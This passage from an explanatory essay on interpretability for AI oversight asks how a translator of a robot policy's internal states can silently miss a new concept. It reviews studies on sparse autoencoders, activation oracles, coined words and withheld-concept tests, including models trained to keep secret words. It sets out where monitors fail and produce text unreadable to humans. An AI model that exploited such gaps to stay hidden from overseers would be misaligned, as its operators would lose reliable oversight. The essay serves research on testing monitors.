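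All the secrets were ordinary English words. If the only change in the robot is a new shift signal, then Δ = (0, 0, 0.8). A translator with no text for that direction still can't describe it, but the engineers now know which direction changed and can look for recordings in which it is strong.

### Finding a pattern that recurs

That search is easy with three directions and hard with thousands. Sparse autoencoders could help, since they split states into features without anyone choosing the features first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these tools are better at discovering concepts than at detecting ones people have already specified. In one evaluation they review, which covered 113 classification tasks, detectors that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's own states. This isn't surprising, because the features contain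 less information than the state. But people can only build a detector for a concept they have already thought of.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, even if it is familiar once somebody sees it. This definition fits the shifting load well, but not a concept that no human holds.

One successful use they describe is finding which features predict an outcome, such as how many readers engage with a headline. The robot's engineers could choose the overseer's surprise as the outcome and list the features that are strong whenever the robot does something the translation gave no reason to expect. If the robot slows gently for badly stacked crates, a feature for those crates should be near the top of the list.

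A general sparse autoencoder may have no such feature if the crates are rare. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite an estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might require a dictionary of a billion features. They instead start with a few examples and search a large collection for similar ones. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens of text, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens and fine-tuned an existing autoencoder on those. This autoencoder covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than one fine-tuned on general text. Training repeatedly on the original examples made it worse on physics text in a different style. So a handful of crate recordings may work better as a search query than as training data.

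They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly rebuilt states. If L is the error on one state, the objective is:

tilted error = (1/t) · log(average of e^(t·L))

Suppose 99 ordinary states have an error of 0.1 each and one state with a shifting load has an error of 1.0. Ordinary training gives that state 1% of the weight, while training with t = 10 gives it about 99%. The features then cover more rare concepts but give less precise control over each one. In a robot, a faulty sensor reading could also receive nearly all the weight, so engineers would have to check what the new features respond to.

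### Putting the pattern into words

The usual way to label a feature is to show a language model examples where the feature is strong and others where it is weak, and ask what the strong ones share. The label is then tested on how well it predicts the feature on new examples. Šekrst and Geld point out that this method can't distinguish what the feature represents from something that merely occurs with it. For example, if a feature represents badly stacked crates and all of those crates are in aisle seven, the label "aisle seven" will score well until badly stacked crates appear in another aisle.

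A description should also help its reader act. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested this in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. For each chess puzzle, they took the engine Stockfish's best moves and the strongest replies, and had a language model describe the plan. A player then tried the puzzle with the description. The score was Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position.

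The descriptions helped language models considerably. On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a description written by o3, and 0.851 with the engine's moves as structured data. Perfect play would have scored 0.877. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 0.195 to 0.580 with the same descriptions, so the text conveyed most, but not all, of the useful plan.

Thirty university students also attempted 30 puzzles from a chess book. The table shows their average scores. In the first column, the opponent always plays the engine's preferred reply, known as the main line. In the second, the test tries up to three replies and follows the one the player handles worst.

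| Help given to the student | Main line | Up to three replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| The book's explanation | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The o3 descriptions beat the book on the main line but fell slightly behind it when the opponent could deviate. Both gaps were small compared with the differences between students. When o3 was the player, its own descriptions beat the book's in both tests, but its score with them fell from a perfect 0.722 on the main line to 0.619 off it. An overseer matters mostly off the main line. A description such as "slow gently before a pallet" may cover every ordinary trip but not help when a person steps into the aisle.

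Naming the concepts was not enough. When o3 received only correct keywords for a puzzle, such as "fork", it scored 0.611, about the same as with no help. For the robot, the label "unstable load" might likewise be much less helpful than the explanation "this crate will topple if you brake hard".

The descriptions also contained mistakes. In one, o3 called a knight a pawn, which could lead a student to the wrong move. Cui and colleagues gave the writer the engine's recommended moves, so it never had to read an internal state. Engineers describing a robot's new concept would first have to work out what the concept makes the robot do.

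### Coining a word

If nobody can find a good description, the engineers could invent a word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, until "Give me a [new word] answer" produced the kind of answer they wanted. They used 2,100 training examples for each word. Across seven concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples.

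The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as a synonym. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because the models respond to a meaning that people wouldn't recognise.

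A translator could have the same problem. If it wrote "lack" for a shifting load, an overseer that is also a language model might respond appropriately, but the engineer reading the log wouldn't know why. Longer explanations were more reliable than synonyms. When they replaced the new word in the prompt, they closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the model's first synonym. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the explanation closed only 32%.

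People had chosen all seven concepts in advance. An earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues instead started from Gemma's own idea of a good answer and made a word for it. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for answers that were extremely good in this sense gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and asking for the opposite gave 3.2. The word evidently captured some of what Gemma rates highly, though the difference is modest and a reader can't tell from the word alone what that is.

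These new words are inputs to a language model, whereas a robot's translator would have to write them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues prevented their model from writing the new words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) allowed it in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. When they asked their model about a new word, it sometimes invented others, such as "poornessily". They suspect that these were garbled versions of the new word, which never appeared in the answers used for training. The robot's engineers could avoid this by pairing the new word with states in which the pattern is strong, as they would with any other label.

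### Counting a concept before understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues stress that people can use a new word to refer to a concept and may still not understand it. Suppose the engineers call the unexplained feature "pattern 17", and the overseer reads "carrying a load, person nearby, pattern 17 strong". The overseer can count how often the pattern appears, detect that it became more common after an update, and record what the robot does when it is strong, but this doesn't establish whether the pattern is dangerous.

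The counts could even be misleading. Suppose pattern 17 was strong on 120 trips and no crate fell, but only because the policy slowed gently every time. An overseer that took the counts as evidence of safety might order a hard stop and cause a crate to fall.

A better test would change what the robot does. The engineers could simulate hard braking on the 120 trips and on 120 similar trips where the pattern was weak. If the crate toppled on 90 trips in the first group and 2 in the second, the overseer would know that hard braking is dangerous when pattern 17 is strong, even if nobody knew what the policy was detecting. The test requires a simulator in which crates can slide, and somebody has to think of testing hard braking. Until the test is run, the label is mainly a reason to look for more evidence before overriding the policy.

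Understanding a concept may take people much longer. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned some unfamiliar concepts from examples alone, but people may never learn a given concept. In 2025, nine years after AlphaGo played move 37, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood the general idea behind it.

### How long the gap lasts

Computing time is probably a small part of the delay for the lighter methods. In the experiment by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, training a new word meant adjusting 4,096 numbers and took about 50 minutes per pass through roughly 1,000 examples on one GPU. A common form of light fine-tuning adjusted 3.4 million numbers and took about 80 minutes. Muhamed and colleagues finished their main autoencoder experiments in under 12 hours on four GPUs.

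Retraining a full NLA takes more compute. The recipe Bazzani and Mossing followed has 500 rounds of reinforcement learning after the warm start, with a batch size of 256 and groups of eight sampled descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training only their two smallest NLAs because of the compute required.

Collecting examples could take longer than any of this. Suppose a warehouse's robots make 400 trips a day, and a load that will shift appears on one trip in 200. At two examples a day, the engineers would need 50 days to collect 100. If the operators retrain the policy every month, the translator will always be behind.

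Stored sensor recordings could shorten the wait. Six months of trips would contain about 360 examples, and the engineers could replay them all through the new policy to get its internal states. The older recordings might be the most useful, because the old policy had not yet learned to slow for badly stacked crates, so those recordings would show which loads slid when the robot braked hard.

The engineers would then have to recheck the old vocabulary as well as the new word, since the Qwen result shows that training for one can weaken the other. If time is short, they can start with the parts most likely to have failed. When only 30% of the detectors could be rechecked, Duan's method for predicting failures found up to 38 percentage points more of the failed detectors than simpler ways of choosing which to recheck.

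Operators can avoid running a policy with an outdated translator by keeping the old policy in service until the new one's translator is ready. This delays improvements to the robot but doesn't weaken its oversight. A policy that learns while it works would need regular pauses in its learning so that its translator could catch up. But if nobody can explain a new concept, the operators could wait for years, and at some point they would have to decide whether to run the policy with only a label for the concept, such as "pattern 17", and a record of what happened when they tested it.

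## How can one test a system for this blind spot?

Engineers can test for this blind spot by creating one on purpose. They pick a concept they know, leave it out of the translator's training, run the policy in situations where it uses that concept, and see what the translator writes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a translator for a robot or a game-playing network. The closest published test used human brain scans.

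### Withholding concepts from the robot's translator

Suppose the engineers can detect 100 concepts in their recordings, such as a wet floor, a half-full drum and a load that will shift. They could train ten translators by the same method, withholding a different ten concepts from each, because a single translator trained without all 100 could describe almost nothing. But this tests the training method, not the finished translator, which will have learned all 100.

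Engineers can withhold a concept in two ways, and both are worth trying. They can delete every recording in which the load would shift, so that the translator is never trained on the pattern. Or they can keep the recordings and remove any mention of shifting from the text. The second method is closer to the case of a real unnamed concept, which the policy already uses but nobody has labelled. It may also be harder for the translator, since Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles became worst at naming the word that was constantly present in their training but never asked about.

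The engineers then have to check that the policy uses the concept in the test states, because otherwise the translator is right not to mention it. A detector can show that the states contain the information, and pushing a state along the detector's direction can show whether the policy acts on it. Without this check, a low score is hard to interpret. For example, Karvonen and colleagues taught models about fictional people, and the models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The states that the oracles failed to read may therefore not have firmly represented the facts.

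Detector results can also be misleading. Bersia and Gaintseva's detectors identified the secret word almost perfectly, but the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the detectors may have recognised the model rather than the word. To check for this, the robot's engineers should train a detector on some robots and test it on others.

### Four outcomes

For each concept, the engineers collect pairs of states that match in everything else. One pair might have the same crate, aisle and person nearby, with the shift direction on in one state and off in the other. They then sort the translations of the "on" states:

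| Outcome | Example when the load will shift |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | "Carrying a load that will slide under hard braking, person nearby" |
| Wrong but fluent | "Carrying a secure load, person nearby" |
| Too vague to check | "Handling a load in a situation that may need care" |
| Marked unreadable | "Carrying a load, person nearby, and another active part that I cannot describe" |

"Carrying a load, person nearby" belongs in the second row as well, since an unmarked omission is also a silent misreading.

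The "off" states show whether the text depends on the concept at all. If a translator marks 80 of 100 "on" states as unreadable but also marks 78 of 100 "off" states, its marks barely depend on the concept. A translator that writes "the load may shift" every time also fails this test, because its text is the same whether the concept is on or off.

The engineers should also decide in advance how close a translation must be to count as correct. For the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a model with the same secret, accepting closely associated words raised the score from 35% to 51%. For the robot, "unstable stack" should probably count, because an overseer could act on it, but "heavy crate" shouldn't.

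The test has to read the same layer and stretch of time as the deployed system. Bazzani and Mossing planted 58 concepts in a language model by adding a direction to its state at layer 12. Their NLA was trained on layer 24, but it described the planted concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18. Averaging states over a longer stretch of text made it worse at naming secret words, because their signal was concentrated at the start of the model's answer. Similarly, a translator that reads an average over several seconds could miss a brief vibration in a robot's wheels.

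### Does the overseer decide differently?

A bad translation does no harm if the overseer would have made the same decision anyway. To find out, the engineers can run the overseer on the same simulated scenes with no translation, with one from a translator that never learned the concept, and with one from a translator that did. Suppose there are 100 scenes of each kind, and the overseer orders this many hard stops:

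| What the overseer reads | Load will shift | Load is steady |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No translation | 60 | 62 |
| Concept withheld | 85 | 86 |
| Concept included | 10 | 84 |

In these invented results, the incomplete translation is worse than none. It makes the overseer more confident about stopping but doesn't help it tell the two kinds of load apart. The last row shows that the overseer can use the information when given it. Without that row, the engineers couldn't tell whether the translator or the overseer caused the failure.

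*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, makes a similar comparison on language models. It fine-tunes a model to follow a decision tree over ten named fields. Every agent that investigates the model sees the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them, and some agents also see a tool's output for those inputs. The agents then predict the model's answers to new inputs, so any gain in accuracy over the agents without a tool is due to the tool.

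### A withheld-concept test on brain scans

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three decoders that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. They withheld 12 broad concepts, such as "animal", one at a time. For each of four people, they removed every training image that contained the concept, even in the background, then tested the decoders only on images that contained it.

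The table shows two of the measures. Object recall is the share of objects from the withheld category that reappear in the reconstruction. The similarity score is how often the reconstruction resembles the right image more than it resembles a distractor.

| Decoder | Recall, concept included | Recall, concept withheld | Similarity, included | Similarity, withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
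| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 95.0% | 91.9% |

MindEye2 kept only 22% of its recall, but its similarity score still looked acceptable, so an engineer who checked only general quality would have missed most of the damage. Removing the same number of images that didn't contain the concept made almost no difference, so the missing concept caused the drop, not the smaller training set.

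The decoders were built on image models already trained on many pictures of animals. They could draw a zebra, but they had not learned which brain activity should produce one. A robot's translator would likewise have the word "shift" without having learned which internal activity it describes. MindEye2 and Brain-IT had also trained on other people's scans that included the withheld concept, and this didn't close the gap. Labelling shifting loads on one robot may therefore not be enough for a translator that reads another.

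These results apply to the warehouse only if a translator writing text fails the same way these decoders do when drawing pictures. The decoders also had no way to mark a scan as unreadable, so the study can't show how often a translator would use that option.

Tests on language models are less strict about withholding concepts from training. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better than chance on seven classification datasets kept out of training, on subjects such as news topics and language identification. But the oracles were also trained to predict passages from a broad collection of text, which presumably covered those subjects, so the researchers had withheld only the datasets.

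### Putting the rebuilt state back

The substitution test compares the policy's actions on its real state with its actions on the state rebuilt from the text. It doesn't need a list of concepts, but it needs a model that can rebuild the state. An NLA comes with one, but for an activation oracle the engineers would have to train one.

For language models whose states are rebuilt by sparse autoencoders, *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a common way to score the test, using the model's error at predicting the next word, L, with the real state, the rebuilt state and an average state:

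score = (L with average − L with rebuilt) / (L with average − L with real)

A score of 1 means the substitution did no harm, and 0 means the rebuilt state was no better than the average one. The same work also compares the model's full next-word probabilities before and after the substitution, which can reveal changes that leave the average error the same.

On robots, Jin and colleagues measured how often the policy still completed its task in simulation. They also rebuilt the states with sparse autoencoders, not from text:

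| Policy and layer | FVE | Success, real state | Success, rebuilt state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68% | 35% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 0.963 | 97% | 98% |

OpenVLA failed completely with a nearly perfect reconstruction, while π0.5 was unaffected by a worse one. Jin and colleagues think this is because OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps. A small error can make it choose the wrong step, and the mistakes then build up until the arm stops moving. So a changed action doesn't prove that the text left out a concept.

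*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the robot models π0.5 and OFT need separate information for each input position, while the robot model SmolVLA does not. A single sentence about the whole state might therefore fail the test on π0.5 even if it mentioned every important concept.

One control is to add a random error of the same size as the translator's to the real state and see whether the actions change as much. The result can depend on how the random error is chosen. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee found a sparse autoencoder's errors more damaging than random ones of equal size. That gap disappeared when later researchers based the random error on the difference between two real states, which is probably the fairer comparison.

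A more specific control restores one part of the state at a time. Take the controller that slows gently when load + 10 × shift is above 1.5 and brakes hard otherwise. Suppose the real state is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the rebuilt one is (0.7, 0.2, 0):

| State given to the controller | Score | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 1.9 | Slows gently |
| Rebuilt | 0.7 | Brakes hard |
| Rebuilt, with load restored | 0.9 | Brakes hard |
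| Rebuilt, with shift restored | 1.7 | Slows gently |

The rebuilt state also gets the load wrong, but only the missing shift signal explains the change in action. If nobody has identified the missing concept, the engineers could restore pieces of the residual until the action returns to normal. The piece that brings the normal action back is a good candidate for something the text left out.

### What the substitution test misses

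A test can easily miss a concept that matters only in rare situations. The shift direction changes what the robot does only when it is about to brake, so its effect doesn't show on a trip without braking. If a revealing situation comes up once in 2,000 trips, a test of 1,000 random trips has a 61% chance of never including it. The engineers should therefore set up the simulator to make the robot brake, turn and swerve while carrying many kinds of load.

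An average score can also hide the failure when it does occur. Suppose the robot succeeds on 96% of trips with its real state and 10% with the average state. With the rebuilt state it performs as well as with its real state, except that it drops every load that will shift, which happens on one trip in 20. Its success rate is then about 91%. If we use success rates in place of L, the score is still high, at 0.94.

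Success rates don't show changes in how the robot does a task. When Jin and colleagues amplified single features in π0.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher on average and still succeeded in every trial at that level of amplification. The engineers should compare movements as well as outcomes.

Even when the actions don't change, the policy may hold a second copy of the concept at another layer or moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest something similar about Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme, which changed only about half the time when they added the effect of an edited description to the model's state. The substitution test also can't detect a false description that happens to rebuild the right state. Comparing the description with alternatives that each contain one false claim can help with this, though the NLA that Denamganaï tested that way did little better than chance.

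### What 100 clean results would prove

Suppose the engineers withhold 100 concepts and find no silent misreadings. If the true rate is p and the concepts are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

| Withheld concepts, with no silent misreadings | Highest plausible rate |
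| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single silent misreading among the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

Testing 100 concepts on 50 states each still gives only about 100 independent tests, not 5,000, because a translator that lacks a concept will tend to fail on all 50 states. Similar concepts reduce the number further. If the 100 concepts form 20 families whose members pass or fail together (wet, oily and icy floors could be one family), the limit is about 14%.

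The 3% is also a share of concepts, not of accidents. One missed concept could be behind most of the crates that fall.

### Concepts the testers can't name

The calculation treats the 100 concepts as a random sample, but the engineers could only withhold concepts they had thought of. Suppose 80% of the concepts a policy uses are of that kind. The test says nothing about the other 20%, and the translator might misread all of them. The overall rate could then be as high as:

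0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 100% = 22.4%

Nobody knows the real share for any policy, and withholding more familiar concepts wouldn't reveal it.

The engineers could extend the test to concepts with no ordinary name by planting them. In a simulator, they could make loads slide only when the wheels vibrate in a certain rhythm during a left turn, then train the policy until it learns to slow down. They would know the rule exactly, but the translator would have no phrase for it. *Pando*'s decision trees are similar, since each field has a name but the combination usually doesn't.

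A planted concept may be unusually easy to read if the policy trains on little else. Some of the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues used were trained on 90% ordinary conversation to reduce this risk. The robot should likewise learn the planted rule during normal work. Even then, a planted concept has to be one that somebody could write down as a rule.

Concepts discovered inside the policy don't have that limit. The engineers could take features from a sparse autoencoder, including ones nobody can label, and keep those that affect the robot's behaviour. Jin and colleagues tested features for such effects on OpenVLA. When they switched off individual features that changed around key moments in a task, success fell from 68% to 49% on average. Switching off randomly chosen features had no such effect.

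The engineers would have no correct wording to compare the translation with, but they could show a reader translations of new states and ask which ones had the feature switched on. If the reader did no better than chance and the translator had not marked the states as unreadable, that would count as a silent misreading. No published work appears to have tried this on a learned translator. The test would cover only the concepts that the autoencoder can find, which may exclude rare ones and combinations like the one in Case B.
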